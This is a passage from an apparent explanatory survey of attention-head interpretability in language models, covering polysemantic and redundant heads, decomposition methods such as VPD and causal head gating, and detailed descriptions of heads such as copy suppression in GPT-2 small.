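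After training, 42 of these units were used for addition, 40 for subtraction with a positive answer, and 29 for subtraction with a negative answer. The average unit had more than two uses. A unit that had originally computed the last digit of $a+b$ typically now also computed the last digits of $a-b$ and $b-a$. Quirke and colleagues call such units polysemantic, and also found them in models that had learned both operations from scratch. But all three calculations turn a pair of digits into a single digit, so one might instead describe them as variants of the same job.

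This ambiguity matters less for the line-width head, because it is hard to think of a useful description that covers newlines and years but leaves out most other tokens.

### What a successor head does on ordinary text

Gould and colleagues measured how much of a head's contribution its name covers. They took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and studied L12H0, the main successor head in Pythia-1.4B. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and recorded whether the model's loss on the next token increased. An increase means that the head had been helping. They sorted these cases by the correct next token and the tokens that received the most attention:

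- In succession, the next token is the successor of one of the five most-attended tokens. For example, "15" follows "administration of 14- and".
- In acronym behaviour, the next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most-attended token. For example, "MT" follows "Microsoft Test Manager (".
- In copying, the next token is one of the five most-attended tokens.
- In greater-than behaviour, the next token comes later in a sequence than an attended token but is not its successor, as when the head attends to "first" and the next token is "third".

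Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss. The other three behaviours made up about a third, and the remaining 28.7% came from cases that fitted none of the four categories. The name "successor head" therefore describes the head's largest contribution on ordinary text, but less than half of the total.

Some of the categories may share a mechanism. Successor heads' bias towards later tokens could produce the greater-than behaviour by itself, but the acronym behaviour is harder to explain as a side effect of incrementing. Gould and colleagues considered the combination of succession and acronyms the cleanest example of a polysemantic component found in a large language model up to then.

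They also point out that both behaviours can apply at the same position. A text containing "the First Limited Corporation," could continue with "Second" or with "FLC". The current token is enough to separate the line-width head's three behaviours, but this head would need information from the wider context or have to promote both continuations at once.

### Surveys of every head in a model

These cases do not show how common polysemantic heads are. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examines all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end. Each feature's direction therefore had one segment per head, and a longer segment meant that the head contributed more to the feature. For every head, they judged whether the ten features with the longest segments were related. All ten were related for only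 14 heads, and they estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

They tested this conclusion on L10H2, whose top features included copying numbers and completing web addresses. Ablating this head increased the loss on both kinds of prompt clearly more than ablating other heads in the same layer did.

The 90% estimate again depends on what counts as a separate job. The top features of L5H10 all seemed to track the context of a passage, but some of the contexts were unrelated. The researchers counted the head as polysemantic, although they could also have called it a general "context head". The method can also miss a head's rare jobs, because the top ten features on its list might all relate to one common job. The 14 heads are therefore only candidates for being monosemantic.

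The census of Mistral-7B in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* used attention patterns instead of features, measured on 102,400 tokens from four novels. The sinks received 60% of all attention. In the median head, the most common of twelve operations accounted for less than a quarter of the head's remaining attention. Only one head was nearly pure, meaning that a single operation dominated its attention. Another 18 were mixed, and the other 1,005 were diffuse.

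Many of the twelve operations differ only in distance, such as attending 9 to 16 tokens back or 17 to 64 tokens back. When the twelve were merged into four broader families, 191 heads fell almost entirely into the family that reads from nearby tokens. So part of the apparent mixture comes from dividing one kind of attention into narrow distance ranges. Most heads still combined different families, including 674 that read from both nearby and distant tokens.

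A census like this can also miss some of a head's jobs. It counts newlines as sinks, so it would leave out the main behaviour of a line-width head. It would label the years behaviour, and much of the long-word behaviour, as "previous token". A head like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku could therefore look like an almost pure previous-token head. Novels also contain little code and few tables or multiple-choice questions, so behaviours specific to those would hardly appear.

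Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, also consider the heads' outputs. They average a head's behaviour over a large body of text for each combination of vocabulary entries, such as "was" attending to "October". They measure how far the head's output in a particular text differs from what these averages predict. Part of the difference comes from unusual attention, and the rest comes from values that the context has changed.

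Many of the heads that depart most from their average behaviour for the same tokens are ones that earlier studies had linked to learning from examples in the prompt. Researchers can use this average as a baseline when naming a head's role, because behaviour that matches it is not specific to the task. But a large departure shows only that the head's behaviour depends on context, not how many jobs the head has.

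### Singular directions within a head

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* criticises giving heads separate names, because heads are polysemantic and a list of names obscures how they are related. If most heads mix several jobs, a smaller unit might be easier to interpret. One way to divide a head is singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) applies it to the QK matrices of heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, to find the parts needed for picking items out of a list.

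Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, use the decomposition on both circuits of every head in GPT-2 small, as well as on the MLP layers. They multiply each part by an adjustable number $m_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\widetilde{W} = \sum_i m_i\, \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}$$

An optimiser then adjusts all these numbers to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_m\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

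The first term measures how much the predictions made with the adjusted matrices, $p_m$, differ from the original predictions, $p$. The second penalises keeping many parts. In the OV circuits and MLP layers, the parts that the optimiser turns down receive activations from an altered prompt rather than being deleted.

On the indirect object task, the optimiser kept about 9% of the directions. The reduced model made the same prediction as the full model in 77% of cases, and its accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", keeping 3% of the directions gave 86% agreement. On a task that requires a number greater than an earlier one, keeping about 5% gave only 33% agreement. A single task may therefore need only a small part of each head, which leaves room for other jobs, but these results do not show that the model uses the remaining directions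 for other jobs.

Ahmad and colleagues then interpreted three directions in L9H6, one of the three name movers. The first direction gives a very high value to the first token of a text and almost nothing to the other tokens. The seventh separates names, which average 3.52, from words for actions, which average −4.44. The twenty-eighth responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one prompt, "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.

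Ahmad and colleagues interpret these directions as independent computations within one head, but all three could be steps in a single job. A name mover has to distinguish names from other words, and it may need the first token as an attention sink when there is nothing to copy. So a head with several directions is not necessarily polysemantic in the way the line-width head is. The examples also come from the task's own prompts, so they do not show what the directions do on ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the causal role of each direction, and that important computations may be spread over weaker directions.

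Singular directions are also perpendicular to one another by construction, and their number cannot exceed the matrix's rank. A head's jobs need not meet either restriction, and the method of Bushnaq and colleagues drops both. It learns the parts in a separate training process, which requires the model to keep working when the parts unnecessary for a given text are removed, even in the most damaging combination an adversarial search can find. These parts typically span several heads, so dividing each head separately may not be enough to isolate a job.

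## One job shared by several heads

To test whether a job belongs to one head, researchers usually remove the head and see whether the model can still do the job. If the model fails, the head was necessary. If it succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because the head may never have mattered, other heads may already have been doing the same job, or other heads may have changed their output after the removal.

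### Backup heads

In the indirect object circuit, for example, backup heads took over most of the copying when Wang, Variengien and colleagues removed the name movers.

A head in a later layer can compensate for an ablated head because the ablation changes the residual stream it reads, which may change its queries, keys or values. Heads whose outputs stay the same can also have a larger effect than before. If the ablated head's output increased the stream's spread, removing it makes layer normalisation give every remaining contribution more weight.

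A backup head can hide another head's importance. Suppose head A adds 3 to the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John", while head B adds nothing when A is active and 2.5 when A is missing. Ablating A alone lowers the gap by only 0.5, and ablating B alone doesn't change it. Ablating both lowers it by 3, six times the sum of the separate effects.

Ablating heads in combination would reveal when several heads share a job, but there are too many combinations to try. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Researchers can instead use an optimiser to adjust all the heads together, as Voita and colleagues did when they pruned most of the heads from a translation model.

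### Several sets of heads that can do the same task

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, applied a similar idea to Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, left the model's weights unchanged, and adjusted the gates to minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

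The first term is small when the gated model gives the right text $y$ a high probability after the prompt $x$. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$ is the logarithm of $G_h/(1-G_h)$, limited to a fixed range, so it is high for open gates and low for closed ones. A positive $\lambda$ therefore favours open gates, and a negative $\lambda$ favours closed ones.

Without the second term, an open gate would be ambiguous. The head might help with the task, or it might make no difference, in which case nothing would push its gate either way. Nam and colleagues therefore fitted the gates once with $\lambda = 0$ and then, from that starting point, once with a positive $\lambda$ and once with a negative one. They call the resulting gates $G^+$ and $G^-$ and use them to score each head for three roles:

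| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (helps with the task) | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering (harms performance) | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.05$ scores 0.90 for irrelevance and 0.05 for each of the other roles. To check the scores, the researchers opened and closed individual gates. Closing the gates of the most facilitating heads made the right text less likely, closing those of irrelevant heads changed little, and closing those of interfering heads made the right text more likely.

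On questions about syntax, 25.6% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation, and 63.0% scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance. Common-sense questions gave similar figures. The share of facilitating heads was higher for mathematics problems, at 52.6%.

Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds per model and task, and the facilitating heads often differed between runs. They counted the heads that scored at least 0.5 for facilitation in every run, and those that did so in at least one run. The table gives both counts for two of the four models, as percentages of all heads.

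| Task | 1B model, every run | 1B model, at least one run | 8B model, every run | 8B model, at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2 | 72.1 | 1.4 | 68.5 |
| Common sense | 3.9 | 56.6 | 18.7 | 60.3 |
| Mathematics | 38.3 | 81.1 | 25.3 | 75.0 |

Redundant heads would produce this pattern. If either head A or head B is enough for a task, one run may keep A and close B, while another does the reverse. A counts as facilitating in the first run and irrelevant in the second. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task and overlap little. They also conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

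Part of the gap between "every run" and "at least one run" would appear even if the fitting were pure noise. If a random quarter of the heads passed each time, almost none would pass all ten runs and about 94% would pass at least once. The figures for syntax are less extreme, so the roles are not arbitrary, but few heads have a fixed role. The heads that help with mathematics are much more consistent.

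The method can also separate two groups of heads. Nam and colleagues compared prompts that demonstrate a task with ten examples and prompts that describe it in words. They fitted one set of gates to make a 3-billion-parameter model fail when given examples but succeed when given a description, and another set to do the opposite. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth.

When the sixth task was turning singular nouns into plurals, the gates meant to disable instruction following reduced accuracy on prompts with instructions from 98% to 0%, but only from 98% to 92% on prompts with examples. The gates meant to disable learning from examples were less selective, reducing accuracy from 98% to 0% with examples and from 98% to 21% with instructions. These gates were more selective on other tasks. The heads for inferring a task from examples are therefore partly different from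 those for following an instruction, though some tasks seem to need heads from both groups.

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their scores show which heads matter but not what those heads compute.

### A group of heads that retrieves answers from the context

Other heads cannot always fill in for those that are removed. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) reports a limited set of heads whose removal destroys a model's ability to answer certain questions. The model can answer these questions only from the text in front of it, and the answer is not a copy of the words that reveal it. For instance, a head may have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" to produce the name "Yuki".

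Earlier methods looked for retrieval heads by checking whether the token a head attended to was also the token the model produced. This criterion misses a head that reads "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki". Gema and colleagues instead measured how much each head adds to the logit of the correct token $y$ from each source position $s$:

$$\phi_{t,s} = A_{t,s}\; u_y^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_s$$

This is one term of the sum used earlier to describe the name movers. For every head, they added up $\phi$ over the sentence that contains the relevant fact, then subtracted the average total for an equally long stretch of the remaining text. A head scores high only if it promotes the answer more when attending to the relevant sentence than when attending elsewhere, so a head that promotes common names wherever it attends scores about zero.

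Gema and colleagues ablated each head by replacing its query with an average query, so the question no longer affected where the head attended. They compared several ways of choosing which heads to ablate, using a benchmark with contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, are below. The score, ROUGE-L, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

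| Heads ablated | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 with the highest scores | 0.000 |
| 50 chosen in the same way, but from attention weights alone | 0.148 |
| 50 whose attended token matches the output when copying literally | 0.292 |
| Random heads, up to 50 | 0.358 or more |

Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads brought the retrieval score close to zero in five of the six models and to about 0.1 in the sixth. The models could still recall facts from training ("Which country does Paris belong to?") and do simple arithmetic ("What is 47 + 23?") about as well as before. They came from three families and had 8 to 32 billion parameters.

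Gema and colleagues also ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which affect the right answer's logit just as strongly but mostly from other parts of the text. This did no more damage than ablating random heads. They added this test because one could object that the method is circular, since removing heads selected for raising that logit is bound to lower it.

The heads also contribute to answers that require no interpretation. Ablating them damaged literal copying from long texts in five of the six models, although more slowly than it damaged answers that require interpretation. On two other tests that require combining facts from a long text, accuracy in Qwen3-8B fell from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20. The effect was less consistent in the other model families, where ablating the literal-copying heads sometimes did more harm.

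This is good evidence that the ability depends on a limited group of heads, but not that it depends on any one of them. Ablating the five highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B lowered the score only from 0.401 to 0.321. When the researchers also ranked heads by activation patching, only two heads appeared in the top ten of both rankings. They describe the heads as collectively responsible but not individually essential.

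The result is consistent with several sets of heads each being able to do the job, because some of the 50 heads may be backups for others. This redundancy has limits, though, since no heads outside the group made up for the loss.

### Splitting the weights instead of the heads

All these experiments treat a head as a unit that is either present or absent, or at most turned down. They can show that a job needs several heads but not how the heads divide it. For that, Bushnaq and colleagues, led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, split the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

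$$W \approx \sum_c a_c\, b_c^{\top}$$

Each part reads along one direction, $b_c$, and writes along another, $a_c$. The directions and their number are free of the limits that singular value decomposition places on them. Training chooses the parts according to their effect on the model's output. An extra term holds the remainder, so the parts and this term add up exactly to the original weights.

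The model has four layers, each with six heads of 128 dimensions. A query matrix covers all six heads of a layer, so its output has 6 × 128 = 768 entries, and so does the vector $a_c$ of each part. One part can therefore affect every head in the layer, or only one if the entries of $a_c$ for the other five heads are close to zero. The method does not favour either outcome.

A second network, trained alongside the parts, estimates how necessary each part is at each position in a text. This estimate, $g_c$, is 0 if the model can do without the part and 1 if it cannot. Bushnaq and colleagues then test the estimates by running the model with altered weights:

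$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, a_c\, b_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A part with $g_c = 1$ has to stay as it is, while a part with $g_c = 0$ can be set to any strength from 0 to 1. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same for every combination of these strengths. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the training uses random ones and also searches for those that change the predictions most. Further penalties keep the number of necessary parts low and discourage parts that are necessary on many different texts.

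VPD treats parts as unnecessary only if removing any combination of them leaves the output unchanged, which is much stricter than checking only what happens when all of them are removed at once. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary if they were only removed together. Removing just one shifts the logit by 3, so both count as necessary under VPD.

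The strict test also rules out a decomposition with a separate part for every text in the training data, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. Such parts would be useless as an explanation, but they would pass if the test always switched off all the others. When the others can be switched on in any combination, they interfere and the output is wrong. Consistent with this, giving VPD up to four times as many parts did not increase the number it used.

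However, the requirement does not settle every question about backups. If either of two parts is enough on its own, and having both makes no difference, then calling only one of them necessary meets the requirement, whichever one it is.

### One pair of parts behind previous-token attention

Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at the attention heads of layer 1, where the decomposition uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts. Every attention score in the layer is approximately a sum over pairs of these parts. Let query part $c$ read along $b_c$ and key part $k$ along $b_k$. The pair's contribution to the score of head $h$ for a token $\tau$ positions back is, before scaling,

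$$(b_c \cdot x_t)\;\; \big(a_c^{h} \cdot R_\tau\, a_k^{h}\big)\;\; (b_k \cdot x_s)$$

The first factor depends on the current token and the last on the source token, and both are the same for all six heads. Only the middle factor differs between heads. It uses the segments of $a_c$ and $a_k$ that belong to head $h$, and the rotation $R_\tau$ makes it depend on distance.

Suppose the first factor is 2 and the last is 3. If the middle factor for the previous token is 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the same pair adds 3 to that token's score in the first head and 1.2 in the second. If the middle factor is −0.1 for a token ten positions back, the pair lowers that token's score by 0.6.

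By the usual standard, the layer has one previous-token head, L1H1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the token before the current one. But several other heads also give that token substantial attention. The researchers traced this behaviour to a single pair, query part 316 and key part 329. Both parts are necessary on almost every token (96.7% and 99.8%). Their weights are largest in L1H1 but substantial in other heads too. In several heads, the pair raises the scores of recent tokens and has a weak or negative effect on distant ones.

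Two tests supported this account. When the researchers ablated the query parts one at a time, only the removal of part 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. When they subtracted just this pair's contribution from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong. The second test is more specific, because part 316 also works with other key parts.

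The name "previous-token head" therefore describes L1H1 fairly well, but it wrongly implies that only L1H1 does this job. The heads follow the same rule for where to attend, but apply it with different strengths.

The heads do not seem to be copies of one another, though. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read from and write to. For most pairs of heads, the overlap was about what would be expected by chance. Each head can read at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads can carry more information about the previous token than one could. The researchers call this evidence weak. If the heads do carry different information, ablating L1H1 would remove some of the information about the previous token and leave the rest, unlike cases where a backup head replaces a missing one.

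L1H1 takes part in several shared jobs. Part 316 also pairs with key part 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". This pair directs attention to the boundaries between stretches of text. L1H0 and L1H5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, L1H4 to boundaries much further back, and L1H1 to the current token when it is a boundary.

The researchers saw that both pairs were active when the model had to close a bracket. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. At "v", the layer 1 heads collect information about the opening bracket partly because it is recent and partly because it is a boundary. When the researchers ablated the parts of layer 1's attention output that mattered at this position, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015.

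### A detector mostly in one head

Another behaviour in the same layer is much more concentrated in one head. Query part 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". It pairs with key part 218, which responds to "it", and with key part 485, which responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together they detect phrases like "there is" and "it is". L1H3 does almost all of this, with a smaller contribution from L1H5 and next to none from the other four heads.

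The query part also responds to the verb in "she is", but this usually doesn't affect the attention, because no earlier token activates either key part strongly enough. A description based only on what activates the query part would therefore be too broad.

The detector is crude. It often attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Both key parts respond to "it", but part 485 misses some cases that part 218 detects, such as "make it probable".

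Naming L1H3 after this job would be more apt than naming L1H1 after attending to the previous token. Even within a single layer, then, some jobs can be spread more widely across heads than others, and one head's attention pattern cannot show how widely a job is spread.

### Enough for the answer, but not the whole computation

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced whole predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They first looked for the smallest set of parts that still produced "her" when everything else was switched off. Six parts were enough, and their roles are simple to describe. Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", using layer 3's general attention to the previous token. The other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

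The six parts alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But when an adversarial search partly restored the other parts in the worst combination it found, the probability dropped below 0.0005. With the adversarial test included from the start, the set grew to 150 parts, and the probability under the worst combination found was 0.443. Some of the added parts keep the model from predicting other words. So the six parts could produce the answer, but they were far from a full account of how the model does so.

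Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers look for a sufficient subset by switching off everything else, and they say much of the work on circuits does this. Causal Head Gating is open to the same criticism. It finds several sets of heads that are each sufficient when the other heads are turned down, but the intact model may use more than one set at once.

VPD's own parts also describe the model incompletely. The decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 are necessary at any one position. To measure how much the parts capture, the researchers compared the reduced model's loss with the original model's loss at earlier stages of training. "Compute recovered" is the share of its training that the original had completed when its loss matched the reduced model's.

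| Version of the model | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the extra term | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an estimate above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an estimate above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the parts it supposedly needs, the model predicts about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. The increase in loss is small, but it corresponds to a large share of the training compute because models improve slowly late in training.

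The result also depends on how many steps the adversarial search runs. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore have a large effect on the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but they don't aim for perfect robustness, because a strong enough search could exploit accidental interference between parts that the model never uses together. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

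These scores weaken the claim that the method has found the model's true parts. They matter less for the findings about previous-token attention, which the researchers tested directly by removing the parts involved.

In another practical test, the researchers edited the model. They chose a part in an MLP layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon and changed its write direction so that the model would complete emoticons with "o" to make a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers also say they picked a favourable case.

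### Attention superposition

Researchers have used the term "attention superposition" loosely for any quantity that several heads build together, such as the character count in the line-breaking study. Luger and colleagues define it more strictly, as behaviour that is hard to interpret in each head alone and becomes clear only when one looks at several heads together. They exclude the line-breaking heads because each can be interpreted by itself.

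As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real large language model that met this definition. Previous-token attention in Goodfire's model does not meet it. Several heads share the job, but a researcher can recognise it from L1H1 alone, and the model is small.

There is indirect evidence that such cases exist. In *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained 100,000 features to reproduce the output of an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature $i$ moved information with its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns:

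$$A^{(i)}_{t,s} = \sum_h \ell_{i,h}\, A^{h}_{t,s}$$

Here $\ell_{i,h}$ is the learned weight that feature $i$ gives to head $h$. The researchers also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same level of error, and its features were harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. In a separate experiment, training features on two layers together required only about half as many active features as training them on each layer separately, which suggests that some behaviours are spread across layers too.

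Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence of attention superposition. But a feature that can combine heads has more freedom than one that cannot, so we should expect some improvement even without superposition. The advantage could also come from heads that visibly do the same job. For example, many of the features performed induction and relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads. Such overlap would favour combinations of heads, but a researcher studying one head at a time could still see what each head does.

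Researchers have also built toy models that must learn more rules than they have heads. Each rule is a skip-trigram, in which an earlier token and the current token together determine the next one, as in "keep … in mind". *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues that when more of these rules share a source token than there are heads, each rule cannot have its own head, and the model may have to use superposition.

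The interpretation can be uncertain even in toy models. In an earlier two-head example, one head always made the prediction that would be correct after one particular source token, and the other cancelled that prediction when the source token was different. Anthropic's researchers later decided that this was closer to building a complex feature from simpler ones than to superposition, because each head had a clear task.

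Cases are hard to confirm, partly because the definition includes a negative claim. A head that makes no sense by itself may be part of a hidden shared behaviour, or it may have a job that nobody has recognised yet. Luger and colleagues suggest looking for behaviours in the weak activations of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. Finding such a behaviour would require describing everything those heads do, including when they are barely active.

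## Describing everything a single head does

A complete account of one head would state, for any text, where the head attends and what it writes as a result. It would have to hold on ordinary text, including passages where the head is barely active, and be much shorter than the head's weights, which already predict everything the head does without explaining it to a reader. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still listed a description that holds across the whole range of text as a result they would like to see. One of the closest attempts, from 2023, describes L10H7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the indirect object circuit.

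### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue that lowering the scores of names is only one instance of what L10H7 does on all text. Their description has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
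3. Its output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The description replaces two older role names, which describe the same computation on different kinds of text. Researchers had already found "anti-induction heads", which attend to the same token as an induction head but lower its logit. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 had the highest score of any head on both this behaviour, measured on repeated random tokens, and suppressing names in the indirect object task.

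Much of the evidence comes from the weights. Let $u_p$ be the unembedding vector of a token $p$ that the model is about to predict, and $m_s$ the output of the first MLP layer for an earlier token $s$. McDougall and colleagues computed two tables:

$$u_p^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, m_s \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_p^{\top} W_O W_V\, m_s$$

The first gives the attention score of $s$ when the model is predicting $p$. The second gives how much full attention to $s$ adds to the logit of $p$. Copy suppression requires the first to be large and the second to be strongly negative when $p$ and $s$ are the same token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token itself had the highest attention score. For 84.70%, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most.

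GPT-2 small uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so a head that only looked for earlier copies of the current token might also produce the first result. When the researchers replaced the predicted token's vector with the current token's, the match was much weaker.

### Keeping only the hypothesised mechanism

To measure how much of the head's behaviour the description covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. At each position, their ablation changes the head's direct contribution to the logits in two ways:

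- It keeps what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model, at that point, considers most likely to come next. It replaces what the head reads from all other tokens with averages.
- From what remains, it keeps only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token.

After "All's fair in love and", this leaves the head's negative effect on "love" and almost nothing else. The researchers then compared the model's predictions with the original ones, using the KL divergence, and did the same after replacing the head's entire direct contribution with its average. The share of the effect explained is

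$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{filtered}}}{D_{\text{average}}}$$

If the average replacement changed the predictions by 0.100 and the filtered version by 0.023, the mechanism would explain 77% of the head's effect. The actual figure was 76.9% on a large sample of web text and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. The head kept 95.2% of its effect when the restriction applied only to where it reads from, and 81.1% when the restriction applied only to what it writes, so most of the unexplained part lies in the head's output.

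For comparison, succession accounted for 38.2% of what the main successor head in Pythia-1.4B contributed on ordinary text. The two measures differ, but L10H7 seems much closer to having a single role.

The 76.9% figure comes from an ablation that filters the real head, keeping its real attention weights and the real size of each reduction. It therefore doesn't show that someone who knew the description could calculate that share of the head's effect. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say precisely when the head suppresses a token or by how much.

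The researchers also do not fully understand the head's query. If the head simply looked for the predicted token, its query should need only the unembedding directions of the tokens the model is predicting. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post that accompanied the paper, reports that reducing the residual stream to those directions did significant harm. The researchers had long believed that these directions were the main input, because every earlier experiment had fitted that idea. The head also suppresses words that differ from the predicted one in capitalisation, number or tense, more than the similarity of their vectors would suggest.

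Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation that Wang and colleagues saw when they removed the name movers from the indirect object circuit, which the researchers did not build into the description. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the two negative heads lower its logit by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to these two heads.

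Removing L10H7's direct effect makes GPT-2 small slightly underconfident overall instead of overconfident, so the head may lower predictions to limit overconfidence. It may also do so to correct earlier heads that copy too readily. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides some evidence on timing by tracing a head that suppresses a repeated name over the training of a 160-million-parameter model. The head gave the repeated name 0.9% of its attention at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end. The suppression developed after the copying, as expected if it corrects the copying, but the order alone does not establish the cause.

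L10H7 may also be unusually easy to describe. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia models, but none whose output fitted the description as closely.

### A rule that stops at 1986

Luger and colleagues found that a plausible description of the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku did not match its actual behaviour. The head also links the two tokens of a year, and the examples they browsed and the features that QK attribution identified all suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999.

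They then changed only the year in a prompt. The head attended strongly when the year was between 1000 and 1986, but not when it was later. Nothing in the examples or the attributions had suggested a limit, and the researchers do not explain it. Each attribution accounts for the attention in one text, but even a large set of them does not show where the behaviour ends.

The simple rule is right for 987 of the 1,000 years, so it would score 98.7% on a test that weighted all years equally. But the 13 exceptions, 1987 to 1999, are probably among the most common years in a language model's training data, so the rule would do worse on ordinary text.

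### The city that does not belong

Another head in the same model attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. Its examples were hard to interpret. In one, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. Luger and colleagues wrote sentences with one item that didn't belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia rather than to the European countries in the same list.

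A systematic test used 185 generated sentences, each listing five cities and saying that all of them are in a certain country, when one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random attention would do this in about 20% of them.

To find out how, the researchers used the head's weights to compute its query for each country and its key for each city, subtracted the averages, and compared their directions. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of cities averaged −0.47 for its own cities and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices act, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head reverses the sign of an existing association.

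This is enough to single out the foreign city, even though the head has no positive match for it. If each of the four domestic cities scores −2 and the foreign one scores 0, softmax over these five words alone gives the foreign city a weight of 0.65 and each of the others 0.09. Luger and colleagues call the behaviour "same-set suppression", which describes this calculation better than "odd-one-out head" would.

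The rule worked much less well on real text. Some of the head's strongest examples were not about places, and others had attention between places in the same region with no odd one out. The text about a trip to Zambia fits only partly. As the rule predicts, the attention from "Ivory" to the "a" that carried information about Zambia fell from 0.87 to 0.08 when "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast", and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. But the median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above the value for Zambia but far below that for Ivory Coast, so something else about "Ivory Coast" must contribute.

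Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places. The 98% result came from sentences designed around the hypothesis, so it is weak evidence of how much of the head's ordinary behaviour the hypothesis covers.

### Python programs for attention patterns

Writing and testing such descriptions by hand is slow. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write the descriptions as Python programs, whose predictions are unambiguous. They studied every head in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

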